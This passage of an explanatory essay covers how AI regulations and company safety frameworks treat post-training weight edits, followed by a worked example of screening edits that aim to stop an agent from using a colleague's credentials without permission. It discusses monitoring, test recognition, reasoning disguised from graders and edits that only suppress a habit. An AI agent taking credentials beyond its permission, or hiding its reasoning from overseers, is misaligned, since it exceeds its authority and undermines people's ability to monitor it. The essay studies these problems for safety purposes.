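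OpenAI shares the concern, and its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want companies to show that they have adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed capability thresholds. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the criteria for the first threshold would focus on how well people can monitor the models, because OpenAI finds that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow. Lindsey responds to weaker monitoring by building tools that look inside the model, while OpenAI's proposal would make adequate monitoring a condition for passing the threshold. A developer could apply both approaches to an edit by requiring that monitors, including any that look inside the model, work at least as well after the edit as before.

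### What developers must do after a change

The legal duties depend on who makes the edit. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties for its modification if it used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. The guidelines offer this threshold as a rough criterion. The edit that stopped Qwen's loops would use far less compute than that, and so would restoring the few dozen neurons that brought back answers in unlearned models. Both edits changed behaviour, so compute, though easy to measure, is a poor guide to how much an edit changes what a model does.

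The original developer's duties depend more on what the edit does. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes OpenAI's commitments under the EU rules, which include a Code of Practice for general-purpose models. At least every six months, OpenAI will consider whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. This duty presupposes some testing, because a developer can't otherwise know whether an edit has changed capabilities. But a developer who expects an edit only to remove a bad habit might not test for other changes.

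California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the California and EU rules, applies to models the company has deployed externally. It also applies to some internal models, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its internal practice and goes beyond the legal requirements.

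Company rules mostly tie tests to stages of development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that companies typically plan evaluations during training and before and after deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from sandboxed research to employee use and another before public release. Both during training and before deployment, the company evaluates how well it can monitor the model. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, calls for a safety case review before the external launch of a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels.

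Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that before Anthropic uses a significant algorithmic advance in training, it assesses how the advance would affect safety and monitoring. Amodei wants the law to require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they train new frontier models or use them internally, and to let regulators block a release. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company recently completed a behavioural testing goal, for which it built an automated system for finding ways round its safeguards against biological weapons and compared it with the combined efforts of its bug bounty participants.

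OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, also calls for safety checks during training, in the form of structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI describes that as an aspiration. It concedes that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

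OpenAI's guidelines would have developers track whether a model recognises tests and set thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. They also say automated graders should not see the model's reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to disguise it. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, so a weight edit made after training would fall outside them. OpenAI would have to catch the edit's effects in the reviews before internal or external use.

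So under these rules, new work begins when a modification uses enough compute, when capabilities or risks change, when training continues, or when a model reaches a new stage. White-box evidence appears to remain optional under all of them. It comes from voluntary arrangements such as OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four outside assessors. One assessor, Goodfire, will analyse the models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI describes the first assessments as complementing its safety cases.

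### Screening one edit

Suppose a company's agent sometimes uses a colleague's credentials to finish a task, one of the failures that OpenAI's auditors found. It does so in 50 of 1,000 test tasks that offer the opportunity. An engineer wants to reduce this rate without stopping the agent from using credentials it is permitted to use. She sets the pass marks before testing any edit.

She first uses about 200 stored transcripts to compare the model's activations just before the agent takes the credentials with those just before it asks for permission. She then checks which of the resulting directions connect to later features involved in logging in, since such connections helped to identify the features that would change an answer in Anthropic's experiments. This gives her six candidate edits. She adds two ordinary fine-tuned versions, because fine-tuning is often hard to outperform, and two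 edits at random sites to test whether her choice of site matters. The work requires access to the weights and takes more of her time than computing time. It can also miss a better site, such as a backup component.

The same analysis suggests side effects to test, because one direction is also active when the agent reads configuration files and when it logs in with permission. An edit along that direction might disrupt both. The analysis will inevitably miss some side effects.

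She then tests the behaviour of each of the ten candidates on 400 tasks and rejects any that misuses credentials more than five times. An edit with no effect would average 20 failures and almost never pass. An edit that lowers the true rate to 1 per cent would average four failures, but she would still reject about 21 per cent of such edits. Using more tasks would reduce that share.

Three edits remain, and she tests each for side effects on 300 ordinary tasks and 200 tasks selected because they strongly activate the edited direction. Suppose one edit blocks permitted logins in 0.1 per cent of ordinary tasks but in 2 per cent of the selected ones. The chance of seeing at least one failure would be 18 per cent with 200 ordinary tasks and 98 per cent with the 200 selected tasks. Internal evidence can therefore make a test much more sensitive without deciding the result. She keeps the ordinary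 tasks because the selected set would have no advantage if the analysis had identified the wrong tasks.

She picks the best remaining model and has it continue 3,000 real conversations she has not used before. An auditor agent also tries to provoke the old behaviour, and she checks whether the company's monitors still catch the cases that remain.

The remaining check is whether the edit removed the habit or only suppressed it. She briefly trains a copy of the edited model on harmless tasks unrelated to credentials, then repeats the 400 tasks. Suppose misuse rises from 4 cases to 18. She gives the original model the same training, and it misuses credentials about as often as before. The training therefore didn't create the habit, and the edit had only suppressed it. To find out how the edit did this, she looks for neurons that it made much more active on tasks involving credentials, then restores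 their old values to see whether the misuse returns.

Even if the habit does not return, other training might still bring it back. The internal reading can also raise a false alarm, because a direction may stay active after the model has stopped acting on it.

| Step | Agent runs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the original model | 1,000 | Misuse that the grader does not recognise |
| Choose candidates from the internals | None beyond stored transcripts | A better site that the analysis did not rank |
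| Reject weak candidates | 4,000 | About one in five edits that reach 1 per cent |
| Test three survivors for side effects | 1,500 | Damage outside the tasks chosen |
| Test the final edit on new conversations | 3,000 | Rare failures and behaviour hidden during tests |
| Retrain and retest two copies | 800, plus two short training runs | Recovery by another method |

The sequence takes 10,300 runs, not counting the auditor's. Most are behavioural tests, so skipping the internal analysis would save little computing, and the engineer would lose the tasks it selected and its ranking of sites. If the two random edits did as well as her six, she could drop the ranking next time.

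Whether suppression should block the release depends on who will control the model. A company that keeps the weights private and repeats the tests after every later change might reasonably accept suppression. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can undo the edit and bring back the original risk.

The hardest case is an edit that passes every behavioural test but makes an internal measure worse, for instance by making a deception feature more active. This could be an early warning, like the persona feature in OpenAI's fine-tuning experiments, but nobody knows how often harmless edits also raise such features. Until someone measures that, the engineer has good reason to delay the release and run more targeted tests, but only weak grounds for rejecting the edit. The reverse case is clearer, because an edited agent that takes a colleague's credentials in a test has misbehaved even if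 its activations look reassuring.
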